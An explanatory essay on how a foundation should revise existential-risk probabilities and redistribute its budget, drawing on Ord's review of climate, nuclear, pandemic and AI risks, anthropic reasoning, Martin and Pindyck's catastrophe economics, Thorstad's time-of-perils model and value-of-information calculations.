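The test works better on many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a lasting habit. In a large sports betting market, movement was close to the expected amount once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

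People learned the answers to these questions fairly soon. A forecaster who estimates the risk of extinction this century will probably never see the question settled, so the planner must compare the movement with the fall in uncertainty so far, and should also look at the forecaster's record on shorter questions. Even a perfect result from that comparison would not show that the estimates were accurate, since someone can start from a badly mistaken probability and move by a reasonable amount. The test also does not work on estimates such as the expected number of deaths from a pandemic, unless the planner knows how uncertain those estimates are. A rational estimate can swing widely if a small chance of an enormous death toll keeps appearing and disappearing.

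Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most news about long-term risks is weak evidence, so planners should probably worry more about overreacting to it than about underreacting. But when strong evidence does arrive, they may revise their probabilities too little.

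### Ord's review of four risks

Toby Ord's talk *The Precipice Revisited* shows how to review a set of estimates after five years. Ord calls the effect of lower emissions on climate risk causal, because people's actions reduced the danger. He calls the effect of new warming estimates evidential, because people discovered that the danger had been lower all along.

Good news and safety work can lower a probability by almost the same amount. The foundation's good news about danger A lowered its probability from 10% to 5.2% by making the easy world more likely. If safety work had instead halved the danger in both worlds, to 9% if A is hard and 1% if A is easy, the probability would have fallen to 5%. But the probability would return to 10% if the safety work stopped and its effects wore off, whereas the good news would remain true without further work. Further research could also still show that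 A is hard, in which case the probability would be 18% after the good news but 9% after the safety work.

The table sorts Ord's other findings in the same way.

| Risk | Estimate for the next century in *The Precipice* | What changed in the world | What people learned | Direction in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Emissions grew more slowly than in the worst pathway | Extreme climate sensitivity is less likely | Down |
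| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Russia invaded Ukraine, and arsenals seemed likely to grow | Nothing comparable | Up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | New technology could detect unknown pathogens, while language models could help people make them | Health institutions were weaker than Ord had thought, and airborne infection mattered more than epidemiologists had thought | Mixed |
| AI | 1 in 10 | Large companies began to race, and governments began to respond | AI systems can learn a great deal about human values from text | Mixed |

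Some developments fit more than one category. The Covid vaccines arrived within a year partly because researchers had developed new methods, but the pandemic also showed that vaccines could be developed faster than experts had thought possible. If Covid came from a laboratory, risky research was more dangerous than most people had believed. At the time of Ord's talk, credible investigations were about evenly split on whether it did.

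In the nuclear case, the probability of war rose, but the probability that a war would lead to existential catastrophe also needed to be reassessed. Ord had given a low estimate partly because nobody knew of a scientifically plausible way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that argument.

Ord did not publish new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had moved far enough to change the rounded figures. Rounding avoids false precision, but a planner may need finer figures. A risk that doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would still round to 1 in 1,000, but the increase could affect how the foundation divides its budget.

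### How much warming a given amount of carbon causes

Climate scientists measure the planet's response to carbon by its equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Without feedbacks, that warming would be about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change as well. These feedbacks make the sensitivity higher and much harder to estimate.

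The IPCC's old likely range for climate sensitivity, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, had barely changed in forty years. The newer range of 2.5°C to 4°C makes both very mild and very severe warming less likely. According to Ord, the IPCC also gave a 95% chance that the sensitivity is below 5°C.

The same evidence can lower one probability and leave another nearly unchanged. The midpoint of the likely range rose slightly, from 3°C to 3.25°C, so a planner interested in ordinary climate damage might have seen little good news in the revision. Ord saw more because he was concerned with existential risk, much of which came from the chance of extreme warming.

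### The retirement of the highest emissions scenarios

RCP8.5 is the worst of the four standard emissions pathways that Ord discussed. It assumes heavy use of fossil fuels, especially coal, and leads to between 4.2°C and 5.4°C of warming by 2100, according to The New Republic's *Trump Twisted Climate Debate Beyond Recognition*. Scientists later replaced it with a similar scenario called SSP5-8.5.

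In April 2026, the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate models dropped this level of emissions. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Their seven new scenarios run from Very Low to High. In the High scenario, governments roll back their climate policies, and global emissions in 2100 are about a third higher than today's. The group expects the scenarios to produce warming of about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C by 2100.

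The change does not rule out extreme warming. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* points out that climate sensitivity is still uncertain and that the new High scenario could lead to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. The most hopeful scenarios have also gone. One scenario designer told the climate website Carbon Brief that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without significantly exceeding it first (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). Another said the world was still on course for 2.5°C to 3°C.

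RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) describes the replacement of older climate scenarios as routine. Designers update the scenarios for each round of modelling so that they start from recent emissions and account for new policies. In May 2026, President Trump claimed that the United Nations' "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, but the IPCC had published no such admission, and it neither makes nor owns the scenarios.

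Scientists and commentators disagree about whether people lowered this risk or discovered that it had been low all along. *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026) credits climate action with lowering it. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe says global emissions followed RCP8.5 closely until 2015, when cheaper clean energy and the policies that followed the Paris Agreement began to pull them away from it.

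The political scientist Roger Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, welcomes the decision but denies that cheaper renewables or climate policy made the high scenarios implausible. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, argues that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start. It required the world to burn about seven times as much coal in 2100 as in 2015. At a steady rate of growth, coal use would have risen by about 26% in the first ten years, but Liebreich says actual use rose by less than 10%.

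Renewables and climate policy may have helped to slow the growth of coal, so that slow growth does not settle whether RCP8.5 was plausible to begin with. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), Pielke discusses better evidence from a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel. Ausubel found that carbon per unit of energy had been declining since 1900, long before governments had climate policies. That trend gave people a reason to doubt RCP8.5 at the outset.

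Both sides may be partly right, because a scenario can start out unlikely and become even less likely when people act. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* quotes three climate scientists who say RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome. The new High scenario gives some indication of how lasting the improvement is. Its designers assumed that governments would reverse their policies, and they still expected a weaker greenhouse effect than in SSP5-8.5. In their judgement, a political reversal alone would not bring back the old worst case. By September 2026, Pielke was asking whether even the new High scenario is plausible.

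### Can emissions scenarios have probabilities?

Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Other researchers have published probabilistic emissions forecasts, but the group says these depend on methods and subjective judgements that many of its colleagues do not share. It requires only that each scenario be plausible, which it defines as having a non-negligible chance of occurring.

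This caution is reasonable because emissions depend on what governments and companies decide, and a forecast could influence those decisions. The scenarios also have uses that do not require probabilities. For example, researchers may need a high-emissions case to model how ice sheets respond to strong warming. According to RealClimate, the RCPs were originally meant to cover 99% of the emissions scenarios in the published literature. But that range does not indicate how likely the scenarios are, because researchers may publish many unlikely ones.

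The designers still have to make some judgements about likelihood. Calling SSP5-8.5 implausible means judging that its chance is negligible, and they expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between. If the designers give no probabilities, readers may supply their own. In 2021, two prominent scientists described RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" pathway, which many readers would take to mean the expected future.

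How much a planner should revise after dropping RCP8.5 depends on the probability they had given it. A planner who had put it at 2% should make only a small revision, and should have expected to make it, because they thought other outcomes were far more likely. One who had treated it as the expected future has to rebuild much of the plan. Planners therefore need at least a rough probability, even if the scenario designers have good reasons not to provide one.

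### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have become a disaster but did not. It can make people more or less worried, because it suggests that such events are more common than people thought, but its safe outcome also suggests that safeguards work.

Suppose the foundation studies a kind of military crisis that could cause a nuclear war. It thinks safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong. Half of such crises lead to war if safeguards are weak, and a tenth do if they are strong. The foundation knows of one crisis in the past fifty years, which ended peacefully. By Bayes' rule, the chance that safeguards are weak falls from 50% to 36%, and the chance that the next crisis leads to war is about 24%. If there is one crisis every fifty years, the chance of a nuclear war starting this way is about 0.5% a year.

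Newly opened archives then reveal four more crises, which also ended peacefully. The chance that safeguards are weak falls to 5%, and the chance that a crisis leads to war falls to 12%. But crises now seem to happen every ten years, so the annual danger rises to about 1.2%. The foundation had been underestimating the danger, though by less than the fivefold increase in known crises might suggest. All these figures are invented.

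People often notice only that a near miss ended well. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who knew that earlier missions had escaped harm by luck made riskier choices than people who did not. A planner can guard against this by making separate estimates of how often crises occur and how often they turn into disasters.

Ord regards Covid as a warning shot because it helped people imagine a catastrophe that disrupts the whole world. Many biosecurity specialists expected governments to spend heavily at first and then lose interest. But Ord found even the initial spending disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

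### Anthropic shadow

In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on their own history will tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that kill everyone, because such disasters leave nobody to record them. This is an example of anthropic reasoning, which accounts for the fact that people can observe only a world in which they exist.

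Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe during some long period. Catastrophes strike 500 of them, and people survive on only five of those (1%). Of the 505 planets still inhabited at the end, only about 1% have any record of a catastrophe, even though the true risk was 50%.

The shadow is much weaker if most catastrophes leave survivors. If people had survived on 80% of the stricken planets, 400 of the 900 inhabited planets (44%) would have had a catastrophe. Ord thinks humanity would very probably recover from a nuclear war, so on his view the absence of one since 1945 is fairly ordinary evidence. The argument matters most for dangers that would leave almost nobody alive.

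It is less clear what people on an undisturbed planet should conclude. Suppose they think their planet is equally likely to be dangerous, with the 50% risk, or safe, with a 1% risk. Supporters of the shadow argument point out that survivors on either kind of planet would almost certainly find no catastrophe in their past. They conclude that a clean record is almost no evidence either way, and that the survivors should stay close to even odds.

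The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. People are less likely to survive on a dangerous planet, so their survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose 500 of 1,000 dangerous planets escape catastrophe, compared with 990 of 1,000 safe ones. If the inhabitants count their survival as evidence, they should conclude from their clean record that their planet is about twice as likely to be safe as dangerous, which is a 66% chance of safety.

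An example that the philosopher John Leslie made famous supports this reply. A prisoner faces a large firing squad, and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, because survival was much more likely if they did.

A defender of the shadow argument can answer that the universe may contain a great many planets like Earth. Some people would then survive and find a clean record whether such planets were generally safe or dangerous. If a survivor reasons as though chosen at random from all existing survivors, the record is again almost no evidence either way. If they also give more weight to theories under which more people survive, the odds return to two to one in favour of safety. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is correct, so a planner should check whether the choice affects the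 plan.

Some evidence avoids the problem. In a 2005 paper, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the age of the Earth to estimate the risk of cosmic events that would destroy a planet. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could prevent life from developing. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that the risk is very probably below one in a billion per year. Planners can also study smaller events that leave plenty of witnesses, such as minor asteroid impacts and limited disease outbreaks.

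For engineered pandemics and advanced AI, the historical record is too short to provide much evidence either way. A few decades without a catastrophe would be unsurprising even if the risk were 10% per century, so estimates of these risks must rely mainly on other evidence.

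## Turning changed probabilities into changed spending

Good news about danger A has lowered the example foundation's probability for it from 10% to 5.2%. The foundation must now decide how many of its 100 units to move from A and where to spend them. It can work on danger B (5% probability) or danger C (1%), or fund a programme to improve the future. The foundation expects the future to be only 30% as good as it could be, even if humanity avoids all three dangers.

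### Dividing the budget

The foundation starts with the value at stake in each problem, which is what it would gain by solving that problem completely. Before the news, humanity had an 84.6% chance of avoiding all three dangers, so the expected value of the future was 84.6% × 30%, or 25.4% of the best possible future. Without danger A, the chance would have been about 94% and the expected value 28.2%, so the value at stake in A was about 2.8 percentage points. Far more was at stake in the quality of the future, since raising it from 30% to 100% would have added 59.3 points.

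The foundation also needs an estimate of tractability, meaning how large a share of the value at stake a given increase in spending would secure. Suppose work on each of the three dangers is equally tractable, and the programme to improve the future is only one-fiftieth as tractable. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending on a problem does the same amount of good. Going from 10 units to 20 then achieves as much as going from 1 to 2. All these assumptions are invented. In symbols,

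benefit of spending x units = w × log(x), where w = value at stake × tractability.

The next unit spent on a programme adds w/x. If it would add more in one programme than in another, the foundation should move money to the one where it adds more, until w/x is the same in all four. Each programme's share of the budget is then its w divided by the sum of all four w's.

| Programme | w before the news | Share before | w after the news | Share after |
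|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger A | 2.82 | 50% | 1.47 | 33% |
| Danger B | 1.34 | 24% | 1.41 | 32% |
| Danger C | 0.26 | 5% | 0.27 | 6% |
| Improving the future | 59.3 ÷ 50 = 1.19 | 21% | 62.4 ÷ 50 = 1.25 | 28% |
| Total | 5.60 | 100% | 4.39 | 100% |

The foundation takes 17 units away from A. About 8 go to B, 7 to improving the future, and the rest to C. A's probability fell by almost half, but its budget falls by only a third, because the foundation still has 100 units to spend and the other programmes also have diminishing returns.

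### What the new division depends on

The one-fiftieth figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because few people have tried to measure how much a given amount of money improves the long-run future. The next table shows each programme's share before and after the news for three values of that figure.

| Tractability of improving the future | Danger A | Danger B | Danger C | Improving the future |
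|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 27% → 16% | 13% → 15% | 2% → 3% | 57% → 66% |
| One-fiftieth | 50% → 33% | 24% → 32% | 5% → 6% | 21% → 28% |
| One two-hundredth | 60% → 42% | 28% → 41% | 5% → 8% | 6% → 9% |

In every case the foundation takes between 11 and 18 units away from A. The tractability figure has much more influence on where that money goes. If the figure is one-tenth, improving the future receives almost four-fifths of the money, while if it is one two-hundredth, B receives about 70%.

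A would keep its 50% share if the same study also showed that defences against it were twice as effective as the foundation had thought. But the foundation should be careful about assuming that they are. Although A is now probably easy, about 70% of the remaining danger comes from the possibility that it is hard, so the foundation needs to know how well the defences would work in that case.

The size of the shift also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit grew with the square root of spending instead of its logarithm, the best shares would be proportional to w². A's share of the budget would then have fallen from 71% to 37%, twice as large a shift as in the logarithmic case. Planners who think returns diminish slowly should therefore move more money when a probability changes.

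The shares describe the best division of everyone's money, so the foundation's own split depends on what other funders spend. Suppose others already spend 40 units on B and nothing on the other programmes. The total is then 140 units, and B should receive 32% of it, or about 45 units, so the foundation should add only about 5.

The logarithmic rule also gives every programme some money, however small the danger. But projects often have a minimum size, and 6 units might not be enough to run anything useful on C. In that case the foundation should either give C enough to be effective or not fund it at all.

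### When a second catastrophe would do no further harm

The value at stake in B rose from 1.34 to 1.41 points, although the foundation had learned nothing about B. Preventing B does no lasting good if A destroys humanity anyway, so preventing B becomes more valuable as A becomes less likely.

The expected value of the future is the product of its quality and the chances of avoiding each danger:

expected value = quality × (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c),

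where a, b and c are the probabilities of the three dangers. Cutting b by a given amount produces a gain proportional to (1 − a), which rose from 0.90 to 0.948. Work on B is therefore about 5% more valuable than before, and so is work on C.

This had little effect on the new budget. If the value of the other three programmes had stayed the same, B's share would have risen to 31.5% instead of 32%. Nearly all the money moved because A itself had less at stake. The effect would have been much larger if A had been very likely at first. A fall in its probability from 90% to 10% would have made work on B nine times as valuable.

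A programme that addresses more than one danger can lose less of its value after good news. One that removed the same small fraction of both A and B would lose about 31%, compared with 48% for work on A alone.

### When a second catastrophe would do more harm

Many catastrophes leave survivors, who can suffer further catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters that reduce consumption, roughly what people have to live on. They measure the benefit of preventing a disaster by willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and in the future, to prevent it.

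In their simplest example, society consumes 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later, but two catastrophes will strike before then unless society prevents them. Each would halve later consumption. People's welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss hurts more when they are already poor. If society prevents neither, it consumes 1 unit now and a quarter of a unit later, so total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

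Preventing one catastrophe would leave half a unit for later. If society gives up a share w of its consumption in both periods to prevent it, its welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w). That equals −5 when w is 0.40, so society would pay up to 40% of its consumption. If the other catastrophe had never been a threat, welfare would have been −3 without prevention and −2/(1 − w) with it, so society would have paid at most 33%.

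Good news about one catastrophe therefore makes preventing the other less valuable, the opposite of what happened with the foundation's existential dangers. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) gives the example of a society that removes the threat of catastrophic climate change. It would then be willing to pay somewhat less for protection from asteroids, even though deflecting one would be no easier or harder than before.

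Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Society would pay up to 40% to prevent either one on its own, so preventing one is worthwhile. Once it has done so, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than the cost. Society therefore does best to prevent exactly one, which gives a welfare of −4.62, compared with −4.73 for preventing both.

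This result depends on risk aversion, which economists often measure by how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The coefficient for this, η, is 2 in the example. An earlier catastrophe leaves people with less to lose in a later one, but it makes each unit they lose more important. If η is greater than 1, the second effect is larger, so the later catastrophe does more harm. If η is exactly 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so halving consumption does the same harm to rich and poor. The two effects then cancel, and a planner can judge each project separately. Research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts η between 2 and 5, according to Martin and Pindyck.

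The foundation's probabilities can show how much this matters when catastrophes are uncertain. Suppose A and B keep their usual probabilities, but each would halve consumption instead of ending humanity. If B does k times as much harm after A as it would alone, its expected harm is proportional to (1 − a) + k × a. The table compares this with the existential case and leaves out danger C.

| Harm from B if A has also struck, compared with B alone | Before the news (a = 10%) | After the news (a = 5.2%) | Change in the value of preventing B |
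|---|---|---|---|
| None, because A ended humanity (k = 0) | 0.90 | 0.948 | +5% |
| The same, if η = 1 (k = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Twice as much, if η = 2 (k = 2) | 1.10 | 1.052 | −4% |
| Eight times as much, if η = 4 (k = 8) | 1.70 | 1.364 | −20% |

### Choosing among several large projects

Governments face more than two catastrophes, and large prevention projects can affect the whole economy. Martin and Pindyck derive a rule for choosing among them in a fuller model, in which disasters strike at random and can happen repeatedly. For each disaster, let w be the willingness to pay to prevent it and τ the actual cost, both as shares of consumption. They convert these into measures of welfare:

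B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

The benefits of preventing disasters add up, but the costs multiply because each new cost falls on people whom the earlier projects have already made poorer. If society is certain to prevent one disaster, with benefit B₁, a second project is worthwhile only if the ratio of its benefit B to its cost K is above 1 + B₁.

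Choosing the best project first and then adding others can therefore miss the best combination. In one example, η is 2 and society would pay up to half its consumption to prevent the largest of three disasters, which would cost one-third of consumption. It would pay up to three-eighths to prevent each of the two smaller ones, which would cost one-fifth each. If society can prevent only one disaster, the largest is the best choice, with a score of 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the two smaller ones scores 1.41.

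New evidence about one disaster can therefore change the case for preventing all the others. The same formulas imply that if society learned that one of the smaller disasters had never been a threat, its willingness to pay to prevent the largest would fall from 50% of consumption to about 38%. A planner who changed only the budget for the disaster the evidence was about would miss this effect.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using figures they describe as rough. Preventing any one of them alone would be worth the cost. But at an η of 2, society should prevent all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At an η of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A change in attitudes to risk can therefore change which dangers society should prevent, even without new evidence about them.

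The rule also covers projects that make a disaster less likely without eliminating the risk, because planners can treat the part of the risk that a project removes as a separate disaster. They can also treat dangers that share a remedy, such as nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, as a single disaster.

Martin and Pindyck extend the rule to "bonanzas", projects such as basic research that raise the chance of very good events. Here too the benefits add and the costs multiply, so paying for one large project raises the standard the next must meet. In the foundation's model of existential danger, by contrast, a better future would give the foundation more reason to make sure humanity survives.

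A private foundation can usually ignore the multiplying costs, because its spending is too small to make society noticeably poorer, but it still has to account for the other dangers, which change the benefit of even a small project.

### Risk that returns every century

The foundation's calculation covers one century and assigns a fixed value to everything afterwards. But if humanity survives this century, it may face similar dangers in the next. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the implications, using a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed.

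The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, and that extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

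At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving this century secures its value, v, and the expected value of all later centuries, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so

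gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The answer does not depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it would be worth only one century. When the risk is higher, the project removes more risk but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

If a project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth more when the risk is low. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries at a risk of 20% and 0.5 centuries at 2%. Arguing that existential risk is very high may therefore weaken the case for reducing it. Thorstad (2023) calls this a "dialectical flip" in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He adds that lower risks might be harder to reduce, which would counteract this effect.

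In this model, good news about one danger can greatly increase the value of work on another. Suppose the foundation's three dangers return every century, and the good news about A applies to every century. The total risk per century falls from 15.4% to 10.8%, so surviving this century secures the equivalent of 9.2 centuries, up from 6.5. That increase and the lower chance that A strikes this century together make work on B about 49% more valuable, compared with 5% in the one-century calculation.

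Thorstad gives a larger example, a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risk by 1% of its current level. Under one of several models of the danger, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that this would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved, but they had not included other existential risks. When Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the project also reduced biological risk only in this century, the cost was between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, and the benefit still limited to this century, it fell to between $1,800 and $5,000. For comparison, he puts the cost of the best global health work at about $100 per year of life.

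However, the foundation would still divide its money into shares of 33%, 32%, 6% and 28%. A longer future multiplies the value at stake in A, B and C by the same factor, and it does the same for improving the future if the improvement lasts as long as humanity does. The longer future does matter to a donor choosing between the foundation's work and something else, such as global health.

The cancellation also depends on every century having the same value. If value grew linearly, so that the tenth century was worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 0.5 times the first century's value at a risk of 20% and 5 times that value at 2%. Evidence that the overall risk is lower would then make further cuts more valuable, because humanity would be more likely to reach the later, more valuable centuries.

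Reducing the risk in every future century would also be worth more, but not necessarily a great deal. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in all centuries is worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

### The time of perils

These results change if the time of perils hypothesis is right and today's high risk will eventually fall. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each. Let V be the expected value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

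f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period and cannot exceed one century. The second term, which can be very large, is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of what follows. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The table gives the results in centuries of human existence.

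| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

With constant risk, the same cut would be worth 0.1 centuries. The cut can therefore be more than a thousand times as valuable in a time of perils, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

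The present level of risk now matters as well. In the case with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01% per century, suppose good news lowered the risk in each dangerous century from 20% to 10%. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth would fall from 160 centuries to 90, so a planner would have reason to spend less on the present danger, as one would expect. But if the risk in the dangerous centuries stayed at 20% and the later risk turned out to be 0.1%, the value would fall much more, from 160 centuries to 16. Evidence about whether safety will last can therefore matter more to the total budget than evidence about today's dangers.

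This model roughly reproduces the foundation's original calculation when the dangerous period lasts one century and a long, safe future follows. Good news about A then makes work on B about 5% more valuable. If there are two dangerous centuries and the news applies to both, the increase is about 11%.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. If new technology has made the present dangerous, he argues, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous still. To those who hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, he replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting all countries would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. That might make governments take existential risk more seriously, but not by the orders of magnitude required.

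Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner the best available case that the risk will eventually fall. As societies grow richer, additional consumption becomes less valuable and people have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risk seems to come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, even though each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

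Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates all natural risks combined at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) examines that possibility and identifies 18 premises the argument for it may need, including that AI can solve the other existential risks and that the future will be good. Bernard thinks it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, though he acknowledges that some premises may not be necessary.

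*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It also argues that even if the annual risk is constant, that risk may be much lower than 0.1%.

Planners can give some probability to each of these views. If they gave a 1% probability to the case worth 160 centuries, that case would add 1.6 centuries to the project's expected value, sixteen times what the constant-risk model gives. The decision would then depend almost entirely on whether 1% is a reasonable figure, which is the point Thorstad and Yetter-Chappell dispute.

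### Matching the model to the catastrophe

Martin and Pindyck's model suits disasters that leave most people alive but poorer, such as severe floods or financial crises. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), they convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption so that the model also covers pandemics that kill part of the population. They find that society should be willing to pay more than 10% of its consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because it also faces economic disasters. Preventing those disasters would make preventing pandemics somewhat less valuable.

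The model does not apply to extinction. When η is greater than 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a tiny chance of losing everything would outweigh everything else in the calculation. The conversion from deaths to consumption is also based on what people pay to avoid small risks of dying, and it cannot determine how much the existence of future people is worth.

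For existential catastrophes, the planner should multiply the chances of survival and then ask whether the danger will return. Some dangers may come mainly from a single transition, such as the arrival of a new technology that people later learn to control. The one-century calculation is a reasonable guide to these dangers if the other risks will also fall. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could return for as long as people have the means to cause them. Thorstad's constant-risk model is a better starting point for those.

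Nuclear war needs more than one model because evidence that it is less likely can either lower or raise the value of preventing pandemics. Ord's estimates imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe. The other 49 would leave survivors poorer and more vulnerable to a later disaster such as a pandemic, so a lower chance of these wars slightly reduces the value of pandemic work. If a war did cause an existential catastrophe, preventing a pandemic would have made little difference to humanity's future, so a lower chance of that outcome makes pandemic work slightly more valuable. A government concerned mainly with people alive today should give most weight to the wars that humanity survives. A longtermist foundation may give more weight to the existential catastrophe, so the same evidence could lead the government to cut its pandemic budget and the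 foundation to increase its own.

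## Deciding which research is worth paying for

The good news about danger A came from a study, and studies cost money that the example foundation could spend on reducing the dangers. To decide whether to pay for one, the foundation has to estimate how much the answer would improve its spending. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

### Perfect and imperfect information

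Suppose the foundation has not yet paid for any study, so it still thinks A is equally likely to be hard or easy. It is choosing between two projects, each costing 30 units. One cuts danger A by a tenth, which removes 1.8 percentage points of risk if A is hard and 0.2 points if A is easy. The other removes 0.8 points of risk from danger B whether A is hard or easy. These figures are invented.

| | A is hard | A is easy | Average |
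|---|---|---|---|
| Project on A | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Project on B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Better project in each case | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Without research, the foundation picks the project on A and expects to remove 1.0 point. If it could first learn for certain whether A is hard, it would fund A in the hard world and B in the easy one, and it would expect to remove 1.3 points. The difference of 0.3 points is the value of perfect information. In symbols,

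value of perfect information = E[max V(d, w)] − max E[V(d, w)],

where V(d, w) is the result of project d in world w, E is the average over the possible worlds, and max selects the best project.

Real studies make mistakes. If the foundation buys a study that is right 80% of the time, bad news will make A 80% likely to be hard, and the project on A will remove 1.48 points on average. Good news will lower that average to 0.52 points, so the foundation will switch to B and remove 0.8. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the foundation expects to remove 1.14 points. The study is worth 0.14 points, which is an example of the value of imperfect information:

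value of imperfect information = E[max E[V(d, w) | s]] − max E[V(d, w)].

Here s is the study's finding. The inner average covers the possible worlds given that finding, and the outer average covers the possible findings.

The foundation can convert these values into money using the project on A, which removes 1 point for 30 units. At that rate, 0.3 points is worth 9 units and 0.14 points about 4. The foundation should buy the study if it costs 3 units but not if it costs 6. It should never pay more than 9 units to find out whether A is hard, however good the study is.

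The study is useful only when it changes the foundation's choice. If it reports that A is hard, it has no effect, because the foundation would have funded A anyway. If it reports that A is easy, the foundation switches to B. There is a 40% chance that the study reports this correctly and switching gains 0.6 points, and a 10% chance that A is actually hard and switching loses 1 point. The average gain from the study is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.14 points.

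A weak study can therefore be worth nothing. If it were right only 60% of the time, good news would still leave a 40% chance that A is hard. The project on A would then remove 0.84 points on average, slightly more than the project on B, so the foundation would fund A whatever the study found. On these figures, a study has value only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time.

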